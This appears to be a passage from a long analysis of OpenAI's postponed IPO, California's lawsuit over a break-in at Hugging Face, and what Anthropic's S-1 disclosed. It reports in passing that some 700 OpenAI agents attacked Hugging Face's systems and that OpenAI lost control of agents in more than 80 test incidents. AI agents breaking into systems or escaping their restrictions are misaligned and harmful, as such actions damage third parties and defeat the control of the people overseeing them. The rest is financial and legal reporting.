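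On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company, like that of an employee. Altman and Musk later backed the call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Amodei published his post the day after Altman's interview, so it can't have prompted the IPO decision. However, Altman had already hinted to Shontell at a pact among AI companies to slow down.

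"The moment in society" may also have referred to public hostility. Altman told TIME that "people are pretty negative on AI." Attackers had targeted his home twice in two days that spring, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire, according to ThePrint.

On 19 August, Friar was still holding out the possibility of a 2026 listing, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and a day after it explained the pause in training. Those two events therefore can't fully explain Altman's answer three weeks later. The new developments by then were Astra's release, Coxon's resignation and the public reaction. Either these changed the plan, or 2026 was never very likely and Altman used the occasion in September to say so.

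### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation over the break-in. The complaint alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also argues that the company is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that interferes with rights a whole community shares.

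The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

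California wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation:

80 incidents × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $400,000

1 million misled users × $2,500 × 2 defendants = $5 billion

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Bonta is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices, which is probably the greatest risk for a listing. The order could restrict how the company trains and tests new models, and investors would struggle to price that risk.

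OpenAI's prospectus would have to describe the case, including the court, the parties, the alleged facts and what the state is asking for. It would also have to cover other lawsuits. Florida sued in June on ten counts and named Altman personally, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* described this as a legal risk to the listing. OpenAI also faces product-liability cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or suicidal thoughts. More states could sue, because a coalition of 15 states has demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reported the demand.

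California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. If that is right, OpenAI could not safely be vague about the others in a prospectus, because investors can sue over an important omission and the state already knows the number.

### Was safety the real reason?

Altman had raised a similar safety concern before September. In his June message to staff, more than two weeks before the press reported a delay, he said OpenAI might have to delay its listing because of AI that builds better AI.

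But OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 in June, before the break-in, and reports at the time gave price as the main reason. OpenAI also kept releasing products. Its most capable public model came out about a week before the interview, and the day before the interview, according to Estrada, it introduced a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on that model. It is fair to ask why safety concerns in September would rule out selling shares but not Astra.

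Altman could answer that OpenAI can withdraw a product or pause a training run, but can't easily undo an IPO. A company that expects to make costly safety decisions soon might reasonably want to do so before taking on public shareholders. He told Fortune that society "needs to contend with these models at each level of capability", and that OpenAI had discussed pausing whenever it reached a new level. Anthropic's behavior is harder to reconcile with his view. Its chief executive called for a slowdown in September, but in early November the company was still aiming to list before the end of the year, according to Kitson. However, Anthropic hadn't just broken into another company, so its listing would have been easier to defend than OpenAI's.

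In *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about "apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". She noted that investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI and now had to wait longer to cash out.

Price is the best documented of the present concerns. Within five days of the interview, several newspapers reported that investors had approached OpenAI about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and that the company thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that one person told Bloomberg the extra money could let OpenAI postpone its listing by one or two quarters. But in June Altman had reportedly refused to list below $1 trillion, and by September investors were offering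 more than that, so either his target had risen or price was no longer holding the listing back. The offer also made it easier to wait, because OpenAI could get a good price without going public.

OpenAI also had reason to wait because its run rate was still well behind Anthropic's, and a listing that autumn would have invited an unflattering comparison. It was catching up in sales to businesses, and a few more quarters could strengthen its case to investors. The wider market was also unsettled. Ma noted that the war in Iran had escalated again, pushing up oil prices and inflation forecasts.

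Preparation is the hardest of these reasons to assess from outside. Friar had reportedly worried in the spring that OpenAI was not ready to report as a public company. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) had already called a fourth-quarter listing "unrealistic" because of the restructuring, the missed revenue targets and the customers lost to Anthropic. Nobody has reported how far the work on the accounts had come by September. In November Brockman spoke of being ready in 2027, which implies that some of it was still unfinished.

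Altman would have had difficulty giving any of these reasons on a podcast. Securities law discourages executives from promoting shares before an offering, and admitting that the accounts were not in order would have alarmed the investors he was about to negotiate with. Safety was the only reason he could give freely, so his silence about the others is weak evidence that they played no part.

The safety reason also overlaps with price and preparation. A company whose agents have just hacked someone else's servers would probably have to sell its shares at a lower price, and its lawyers would need longer to write the risk factors. Most likely, OpenAI already expected to list in 2027 because of price and preparation, and the events of early September made Altman willing to rule out 2026 in public.

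Better evidence should appear when OpenAI publishes its S-1, because it must also publish the confidential drafts. Their dates will show whether OpenAI kept answering the SEC's questions through September or put the draft aside. The SEC also releases its comment letters after an offering, and those would show whether it still had questions about the accounts. If OpenAI discloses a "material weakness" (a serious gap in its financial controls) in the prospectus, the delay probably had a practical cause as well.

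The timing of the listing would also help show why OpenAI waited. If it lists as soon as it can get $1.5 trillion, or once its revenue passes Anthropic's, with no change in its safety work, then price or rivalry explains the wait better than safety does. Altman told Fortune that AI companies should not train or release a model without a credible case that they can control and monitor it. If OpenAI turned down a good price in 2027 because it could not yet make that case, that would be strong evidence for the safety reason, since the company would be giving something up to wait.

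### Would public shareholders make a pause harder?

Altman said in Abu Dhabi in June 2023 that he did not want to take OpenAI public because it might someday have to make "a very strange decision", according to Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now*. He did not explain what the decision might be, but he added, "I don't want to be sued by…public market, Wall Street, etc." OpenAI's valuation was then nearly $30 billion.

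He still gave much the same reasoning in September 2026, when he told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

A pause would delay a listed company's products, leading analysts to lower their revenue forecasts and some shareholders to sell. The fall in the share price would reduce the wealth of employees paid partly in shares, making them easier for competitors to hire, and the company would raise less money in its next share sale. All of this could happen within days, while the benefit of a pause, avoiding an accident, can't be measured in a quarterly report. Andrew Freedman of Fathom was probably thinking of effects like these when he spoke of "market pressures" in August.

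In the Vanity Fair interview, however, Altman argued that OpenAI could go public and still resist the pressure. "We will still have a nonprofit that governs us," he said, and OpenAI would remind potential investors that the mission came first. He expected the share price to swing from quarter to quarter. When the interviewer asked what would happen if it fell because OpenAI missed its profit targets, Altman replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He said OpenAI was prepared to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. He had also told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to investors if OpenAI needed to pause or stop its work.

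A fall in the value of OpenAI's shares would cost Altman very little, because he owns none directly and has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. He regrets this, and said that not having equity had turned out to be "trust-destroying". His employees, who would have to carry out a pause, have more to lose.

The law partly supports Altman's newer view. Directors of any Delaware company have wide discretion over business decisions, and OpenAI's directors have more because it is a public benefit corporation. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A shareholder who sued because OpenAI had paused a dangerous training run would therefore have a weak case.

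But a listing would let many more people bring such a case. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need to hold at least 2% of its shares between them to sue over how the directors balance their duties. At a valuation of $852 billion, that is:

2% × $852 billion = about $17 billion of shares

Once the company is listed, an investor with at least $2 million of shares can sue alone on this ground. Very few of OpenAI's current investors could do so, but after an IPO thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could. Most would lose, but lawsuits take time and money even when the company wins.

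A different kind of lawsuit is more likely to succeed. Shareholders of listed companies often sue for fraud after a sudden drop in the share price, claiming that the company hid bad news. They have little basis for such a claim if a company announces a pause, but much more if it hides a pause or an escaped agent. These suits therefore punish secrecy more than caution, which is the best argument that going public could help safety. Altman himself wants AI companies to report serious accidents more openly, and a listed company would have a legal reason to do so if the accident mattered to investors. This protection is limited because many safety problems are too small or too technical to affect a company's value. Lawyers might also advise a listed OpenAI to publish less of what it now discloses voluntarily, since plaintiffs could quote any report in court.

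The foundation's control is a stronger protection than any of this. Because the foundation appoints the directors, public shareholders could not vote them out for approving a pause. But the foundation also has a stake in the share price. If it owns about 22% of OpenAI, a 20% fall from the March valuation would cost it some $37 billion on paper and put the payout from its warrant further out of reach. The warrant's 15-year term does give it a reason to care more about the long run than about a bad quarter. The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness, because nearly the same people run the business and supervise it. California sued the foundation as well as the corporation, which suggests that the state doesn't think this supervision has worked so far.

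OpenAI was already under commercial pressure without public shareholders. In December 2025 Altman said he expected to declare a "code red", an urgent company-wide response to a competitor, once or twice a year to make sure "that we win in our space" (Fortune, 2025). The break-in also happened at a private company. A listing would add to this pressure, and some of the effect may come before shares start trading. On 4 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman had written a memo making "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star". Discounting for time normally means that a dollar earned soon counts for more than a dollar earned later. Any pause that delays a product would therefore reduce time-discounted revenue, even if OpenAI eventually earned the same amount.

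## What a listing forces a company to disclose, and what Anthropic's prospectus showed

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks and from its partners' filings. The same was true of Anthropic until 26 October 2026, when it announced that it had filed its S-1 publicly, though the price and number of shares had not yet been set (Anthropic, 2026). A week later it added its third-quarter results. These filings are the best available guide to what OpenAI will have to reveal, because the two companies sell similar products, rent computing power from some of the same suppliers and are both public benefit corporations.

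Two sets of SEC rules determine what goes into an S-1. Regulation S-X covers the accounts, and Regulation S-K covers nearly everything else, in numbered "items". The SEC proposed changes to its reporting rules in May 2026, so some details may change before OpenAI lists.

### Revenue and losses

Regulation S-X requires three years of audited income and cash flow statements and two audited year-end balance sheets. Under Rule 3-12, the latest figures must be less than 135 days old when the SEC declares the registration statement effective, so a company with older accounts must add newer, unaudited figures. The accounts in the first public version of Anthropic's prospectus ended on 30 June, so they could be used until 11 November. Because Anthropic listed on 19 November, it had to add third-quarter figures.

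*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that some readers had accused Anthropic of leaving the quarter out to hide it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought 26 days had been too short to prepare the accounts. In any case, Anthropic could not have listed when it did without publishing them.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, gives new figures for the third quarter. Revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. It grew 47% from the second quarter, after growing about 144% in that quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter had become an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

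Item 303 of Regulation S-K, known as management's discussion and analysis, requires a company to explain changes like this one, and leaks seldom include such explanations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the two main causes Anthropic gave. The company had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic also disclosed that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

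The net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, and very little of it came from running the business. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes. Suppose a lender puts in $100, and the shares it could receive in exchange rise in value to $200. The company then records a debt of $200 and counts the extra $100 as an expense, although it has paid nothing. Anthropic's valuation had risen steeply, so its notes and similar instruments produced an expense of $21.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The whole loss breaks down like this:

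$0.6 billion operating loss + $21.9 billion revaluation + $0.8 billion other items = $23.3 billion

Revaluing its convertible notes accounted for $94 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The expense stops once the notes become shares, so the operating loss is a better guide to the business.

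A company may also publish its own measures of profit, but Item 10(e) requires it to show how each one differs from the nearest official figure. Anthropic reported an adjusted operating income of $2.46 billion, or 15% of revenue, which leaves out stock pay and the donation charges. This makes it possible to estimate the stock pay:

$2.46 billion + $0.57 billion − $2.0 billion = about $1.0 billion

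That is probably far below its normal level. Anthropic's staff hold restricted stock units, promises of shares, and at least some of these units turn into shares only after an IPO. Companies usually record no expense for such units until the IPO, then record all the expense that has built up. Anthropic's first results as a listed company will therefore probably include a large charge for stock pay.

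The notes to the accounts must explain when the company records revenue and whether it counts partner sales gross or net. Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its nine-month revenue, from customers who pay for what they use, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Anthropic also planned to give a run rate as of 31 October, but the figure was still blank on 2 November. Under SEC guidance from 2020, a company that publishes such a figure should define it and explain how it is calculated. OpenAI has refused to do this for reporters.

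### Commitments, suppliers and customers

Item 303 also requires a company to disclose the cash it will need for contracts it has already signed. For Anthropic, the total was about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Roughly half, $447.5 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes. Contracts worth $213.8 billion let Anthropic exit or depend on conditions not yet met, which leaves about $682 billion on firmer terms. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts with no fixed amount.

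Anthropic owed $69.8 billion of this within 12 months of 30 September. Its third-quarter revenue annualizes to slightly less:

$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion

Anthropic has other costs too, so it has to keep growing, draw on its savings or raise more money. At the end of September, before the IPO, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit.

At the end of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn put Anthropic's own commitments, as the October filing described them, at up to $750 billion, about 70 times as much. Many customers could reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warned that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its commitments.

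US accounting rules require a company to report every customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name it. A draft prospectus that leaked in September showed two such customers, each providing 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) calculated that this was about $550 million each. Some investors guessed that the two were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which also offer competitors' models. Anthropic may have become less dependent on them since. By September 2026 it had about 250 customers that had each spent more than $10 million in the past year, and a customer still paying $550 million a year would have provided less than 2% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

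Item 601 requires a company to attach its most important contracts as exhibits. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits, which show how closely its suppliers and investors overlap. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The Broadcom notes cover Anthropic's rent for chips from the company. They carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. If the interest compounds once a year, a debt of $42 billion would grow to about $50 billion in two years.

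Companies must also report their dealings with insiders. Item 404 covers transactions above $120,000 with directors, executive officers, their close relatives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. An S-1 must cover three years of these transactions. The threshold is low enough that any sizable contract with a large voting shareholder should appear.

### Risk factors and lawsuits

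Item 105 requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares. Companies usually list many, because an investor can't easily complain that a company hid a risk it disclosed in the prospectus. A long list is therefore weak evidence that a company is in danger, and changes to the list from one version to the next are more informative.

Anthropic amended the safety risks in its prospectus on 2 November. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models, and one of the policy's thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In the amended prospectus, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan also depends on AI that helps build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its competitors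 without it. Anthropic's business therefore depends on the same progress that would trigger stronger safeguards.

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic played down the danger of AI in the filing and mentioned existential risk only briefly. This is partly a judgment about tone, from a writer who thinks the danger is severe. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to be brief, because it was trying to sell shares and wanted to look like a normal company. It had little legal reason, since the law punishes companies for leaving risks out.

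The filing also clarified what Amodei's September call for slower AI development meant for Anthropic. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic will admit permanent outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow its work only if the rest of the industry does too. Investors need to know this because a slowdown by Anthropic alone would cost them much more than an industry-wide one.

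Item 103 covers lawsuits, but it lets a company leave out a case that is mainly about damages if the claim is for no more than 10% of its current assets, meaning cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. Anthropic reported about $131 billion on hand in the first version of its filing. If all of that counted as current assets, the rule would have let it omit damages claims of up to about $13 billion. In practice, companies disclose smaller cases, partly because an omission could itself lead to a lawsuit.

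Anthropic had settled a copyright suit brought by authors and made a $450 million payment on 19 August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The next payment was due on 25 September 2027 or 30 days after a "qualifying funding event", whichever came first. If an IPO counts as such an event, the listing brought that payment forward by about nine months.

### Pay and votes

Item 402 requires a company to publish the pay of its chief executive, its chief financial officer and its three other best-paid executive officers. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each received a salary of $654,167 in 2025, and the filing valued their stock and options at about $13 million, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The other five founders do not appear in the pay tables because Anthropic does not class them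 as executive officers, even though they have titles such as chief compute officer. Gerut inferred that they had received the same awards, since all seven hold identical numbers of options and stock units that are about to vest.

Items 202 and 403 deal with control. A company has to describe the rights attached to each kind of share and list its directors' and executives' holdings, along with those of every investor above 5%. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one to the public, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them on its cover:

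| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |

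The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in Anthropic and are supposed to keep the company to its public mission. They choose most of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so they decide the election of the other directors even if all the public shareholders vote against them. Each founder owns about 1.4% to 1.5% of the company, which adds up to about a tenth of the shares.

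Mowshowitz found that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left, though someone who read only the cover could easily think it was in charge. Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked designed for good corporate governance, not specifically for AI safety.

Because one holder has more than half of the votes, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq and is exempt from some rules on independent directors. OpenAI would probably qualify too, since its foundation appoints the entire board.

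### Lawsuits over the prospectus, and the reports that follow

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who buy shares in an IPO sue over an important error in the prospectus, but it limits how much they can recover. Suppose OpenAI sold $50 billion of shares, and the price fell 20% below the offering price after the company admitted such an error. The buyers could claim up to $10 billion, minus any part of the fall that OpenAI could show had another cause. They would have to sue within a year of when they discovered or should have discovered the error, and no later than three years after the offering.

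US law protects a listed company from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided it gave proper warnings, but this protection does not cover forecasts made in an IPO. Companies therefore tend to keep detailed forecasts out of the prospectus. For example, OpenAI's projected cash burn of $63 billion in 2027 may not appear in its S-1, even though investors have seen the figure.

After the listing, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K, with audited accounts, and a quarterly report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Deadlines are longer at first. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", so it has 90 days to file its first annual report, until 31 March 2027. Investors who sue over these reports usually have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which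 makes such suits harder to win than suits over the prospectus.

Management of a newly listed company also doesn't have to formally assess its financial controls, and the auditor doesn't have to check them, until the second annual report. If OpenAI listed in mid-2027, that would be the report for 2028, due in early 2029. The delay only partly addresses Friar's reported worry about readiness, because the chief executive and CFO must certify the company's reports from the start.

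A public company must report some events on Form 8-K within four business days, rather than waiting for its next quarterly report. These include a major new contract, a change of auditor and a serious cyberattack on its systems. For a cyberattack, the four days start when the company decides that the attack is serious enough to matter to investors. The cyberattack requirement would not clearly have covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

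Insiders report their own trades on Form 4, normally within two business days. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported selling 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). The sale came eight days after the listing, so an ordinary 180-day lock-up can't have applied to those shares. Rao had bought them the same day for $1.1 million by exercising old stock options. If OpenAI lists, Friar will have to report her trades publicly in the same detail, as will shareholders with more than 10%, such as Microsoft.

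### What stays hidden

Anthropic's filing does not show what each model costs or earns. In the first half of 2026, computing for customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion, according to Kahn. This is more than outsiders know about OpenAI, but nobody can use it to work out whether a particular version of Claude made a profit. Anthropic also claims to earn more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. The two amounts above give a lower figure:

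$16.3 billion ÷ ($2.4 billion + $9.7 billion) = $1.35

Anthropic evidently defines its spending more narrowly for this claim, or measures it over a different period.

Companies may also black out parts of the contracts they attach, without asking the SEC first, if the terms are confidential and not important to investors. Amazon did this with the milestone that would have obliged it to invest $35 billion in OpenAI. The milestone was arguably unimportant to investors in a company as large as Amazon, but OpenAI would have found that harder to argue, because $35 billion was likely to exceed its revenue for all of 2026.

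The disclosure rules mostly don't cover safety testing. No item of Regulation S-K specifically requires a company to report what a model did in tests, how often it escaped its restrictions or how many people work on preventing that. A company has to disclose such things only if they matter to investors. Anthropic's warning about accelerating progress met that standard, but the company didn't give the measurements behind its statement that a threshold is near. After OpenAI lists, the main sources on safety will still be the reports that AI companies publish voluntarily and those of outside evaluators.

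### How well the leaks held up

Anthropic's filings make it possible to check a year of leaks. The revenue figures were very good, and the others were mixed:

| | Reported before | In the filings |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion or $4.8 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | More than $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter | About $559 million (forecast) | $974 million |
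| Revenue, third quarter | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 11% | 15% |
| Commitment to Google's cloud | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion, then $121.3 billion |
| All commitments | At least $518 billion | $895.4 billion |

The unofficial revenue figures were all within 2% of the official ones. The higher one for the first quarter comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt to reconstruct the filing in advance from press reports, company announcements and a competitor's prospectus. Mowshowitz quoted the third-quarter figures from Bloomberg before the amendment appeared. The error in the leaked margin was equivalent to about $600 million of profit. That figure may have used a different definition, since each company decides what to leave out of an adjusted margin, whereas revenue has a standard definition.

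Anthropic's commitments grew so quickly that the leaked total was soon out of date. According to Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, the $518 billion figure came from the draft prospectus that Reuters had seen in September and covered six partners over about ten years. The November total covered every supplier over almost twenty years and included contracts signed in October. In the leaked draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was money that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of usage, which was close to the comparable November share of about 76%.

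Leaks about people and control were less precise. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) correctly reported in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the founders would get stock with extra votes, but the exact figure of 50.1% became public only with the filing. Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) is harder to judge. Gerut's account puts Amodei's salary and stock at about $13.7 million. The SEC's tables also count other benefits, such as personal security, which might explain the difference.

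### What OpenAI would have to reveal

The accounting notes in OpenAI's S-1 would settle how it counts partner sales, on which Axios and Reuters disagree, and show whether income from Microsoft's Azure customers had inflated earlier figures. If OpenAI wanted to use its run rate to attract investors, it would have to define the term, and a mistake like the $70 billion reported in September would be much less likely.

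OpenAI would have to disclose its payments to Microsoft, either in its accounts or under Item 404, because Microsoft owns far more than 5% of the company. Press reports since 2025 have put the payments at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If that rate still applied to all of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft $2 billion that quarter. The S-1 would show the actual amount, and probably when the payments end.

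Item 404 would cover some of the suppliers that have invested in OpenAI, but perhaps not all of them. At the March valuation, the new shares of Amazon and Nvidia would come to:

Amazon: $50 billion ÷ $852 billion = 5.9%

Nvidia: $30 billion ÷ $852 billion = 3.5%

On these figures, OpenAI would have to disclose its dealings with Amazon because Amazon would be a large shareholder, but not those with Nvidia, unless Nvidia already owned enough shares from earlier. A big contract with Nvidia might still appear among the exhibits. Most public information about Amazon's investment comes from Amazon's SEC filings, which give the terms of the share purchase but not everything OpenAI buys from Amazon.

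OpenAI's compute commitments are the least certain of its figures. Reported totals range from $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, and they mix signed contracts with plans. In its S-1, OpenAI would have to separate the two, show when the main payments fall due and describe the contracts it can't easily leave. The most useful figure would be the payments due in the first year. From 2027, the Oracle contract alone reportedly costs about one and a half times OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue each year. Anthropic's example suggests that a total leaked months earlier could be far too low by the time OpenAI files.

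Outsiders know only from press reports roughly how much stock OpenAI's employees have sold in tender offers. The S-1 would give the yearly cost of stock pay and how much of that cost OpenAI had put off until the IPO. It would also give the pay of Altman, Friar and three other executives. OpenAI would become legally liable for the accuracy of Altman's statement that he owns no shares directly. Senior researchers might not appear at all, as with five of Anthropic's founders.

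The foundation's powers are better known, because OpenAI has published a summary of them. The foundation's current shareholding is uncertain, but Item 403 would require OpenAI to disclose the figure. OpenAI would also have to attach its charter and bylaws, which should show who can change the foundation's right to appoint the board and whether that right ends if the foundation sells most of its shares. Buyers of OpenAI's shares would need to know both, and the published summary does not settle either.

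## November 2026: Anthropic lists first and OpenAI's private round falls short

Rolfes, Nolan and bankers had between them pointed to two advantages of listing first. First, once an AI developer's shares trade, investors can work out how much they are paying for each dollar of its revenue, and they may refuse to pay more for a competitor's. Second, many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so a fund that has just bought a lot of Anthropic stock has less room for OpenAI.

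Lise Buyer, the IPO adviser, saw an advantage in going second because the second company can see which questions investors ask, which terms they accept and what price they will pay before it sets its own terms and price. In August, Friar told staff that it was "OK" if Anthropic listed first, perhaps in September. Anthropic listed on 19 November, so OpenAI spent the autumn asking private investors for money while many of them were waiting to buy Anthropic shares.

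### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic first marketed 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* that investors had ordered close to seven times that number by Sunday 15 November. Three days later Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 980 million shares at $83.

Press reports of how much it raised range from $81 billion, in The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026), to $107.3 billion, in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, and finally $119.5 billion. All three are right, because each one includes more than the last:

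980 million shares in the offering × $83 = $81.3 billion

\+ 313 million shares sold privately × $83 = $26.0 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion

\+ 147 million extra shares × $83 = $12.2 billion, for a total of $119.5 billion

The private sale took place alongside the IPO at the same price. The buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, according to Anthropic (2026). The extra shares came from the underwriters' usual option to sell about 15% more than planned if demand is strong. Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees, and the other $2 billion went to existing holders who sold shares.

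The fairest comparison with SpaceX leaves out the private sale. On that basis, Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion against SpaceX's $75 billion, or $93.5 billion against $86.2 billion with the extra shares. Anthropic holds the record for the amount raised either way. It does not hold the record for valuation, because SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion at its IPO price, although Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) says it does.

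The price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.49 trillion, counting the shares that staff could still receive through options and stock units. Over the summer investors had expected $2 trillion. Part of the difference comes from the market, since the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that is heavy in technology, had fallen 13% from its peak in early October. If Anthropic's expected value had fallen by the same percentage:

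$2 trillion × 0.87 = $1.74 trillion

That accounts for about half the gap, and perhaps more, because AI stocks may have fallen further than the index. The rest may be the discount underwriters like to give their clients. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, up 17%, valuing Anthropic at almost exactly $1.74 trillion.

Some investors did not want the shares at $83. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the valuation "too rich for our tastes", according to Krudy (2026) in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the offering or just after it, because better chances to buy often come later.

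Fisher's advice looked good for about a week. On 24 November Anthropic's shares traded at roughly $82, below the IPO price, so anyone who had bought at the first day's close had lost 16% in three trading days. SpaceX's shares had taken about a month to fall that far. Unlike SpaceX's, Anthropic's shares then recovered. They passed $110 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and by 4 December they were at about $120, some 45% above the IPO price, according to Forlini. That valued Anthropic at roughly $2.2 trillion, more than investors had expected in the summer.

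The share price recovered around the time Anthropic joined an index of large companies, and funds that track the index have to buy its shares. The IPO had put only about 6% of the shares on the market, so this buying could move the price a long way. The recovery therefore doesn't entirely reflect investors' view of Anthropic's business, and the price could fall again when lock-ups end.

### OpenAI's private round

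When the talks began in mid-September, OpenAI based its price of at least $1.5 trillion on growing demand for Codex and on its latest models, as Dina reported. Over the next eleven weeks both the price and the amount came down:

| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation before the new money |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Not settled | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted |
| 29 September | At least $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
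| 22 October | Up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 6 November | $11 billion received, up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| 1 December | About $11 billion received, $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |

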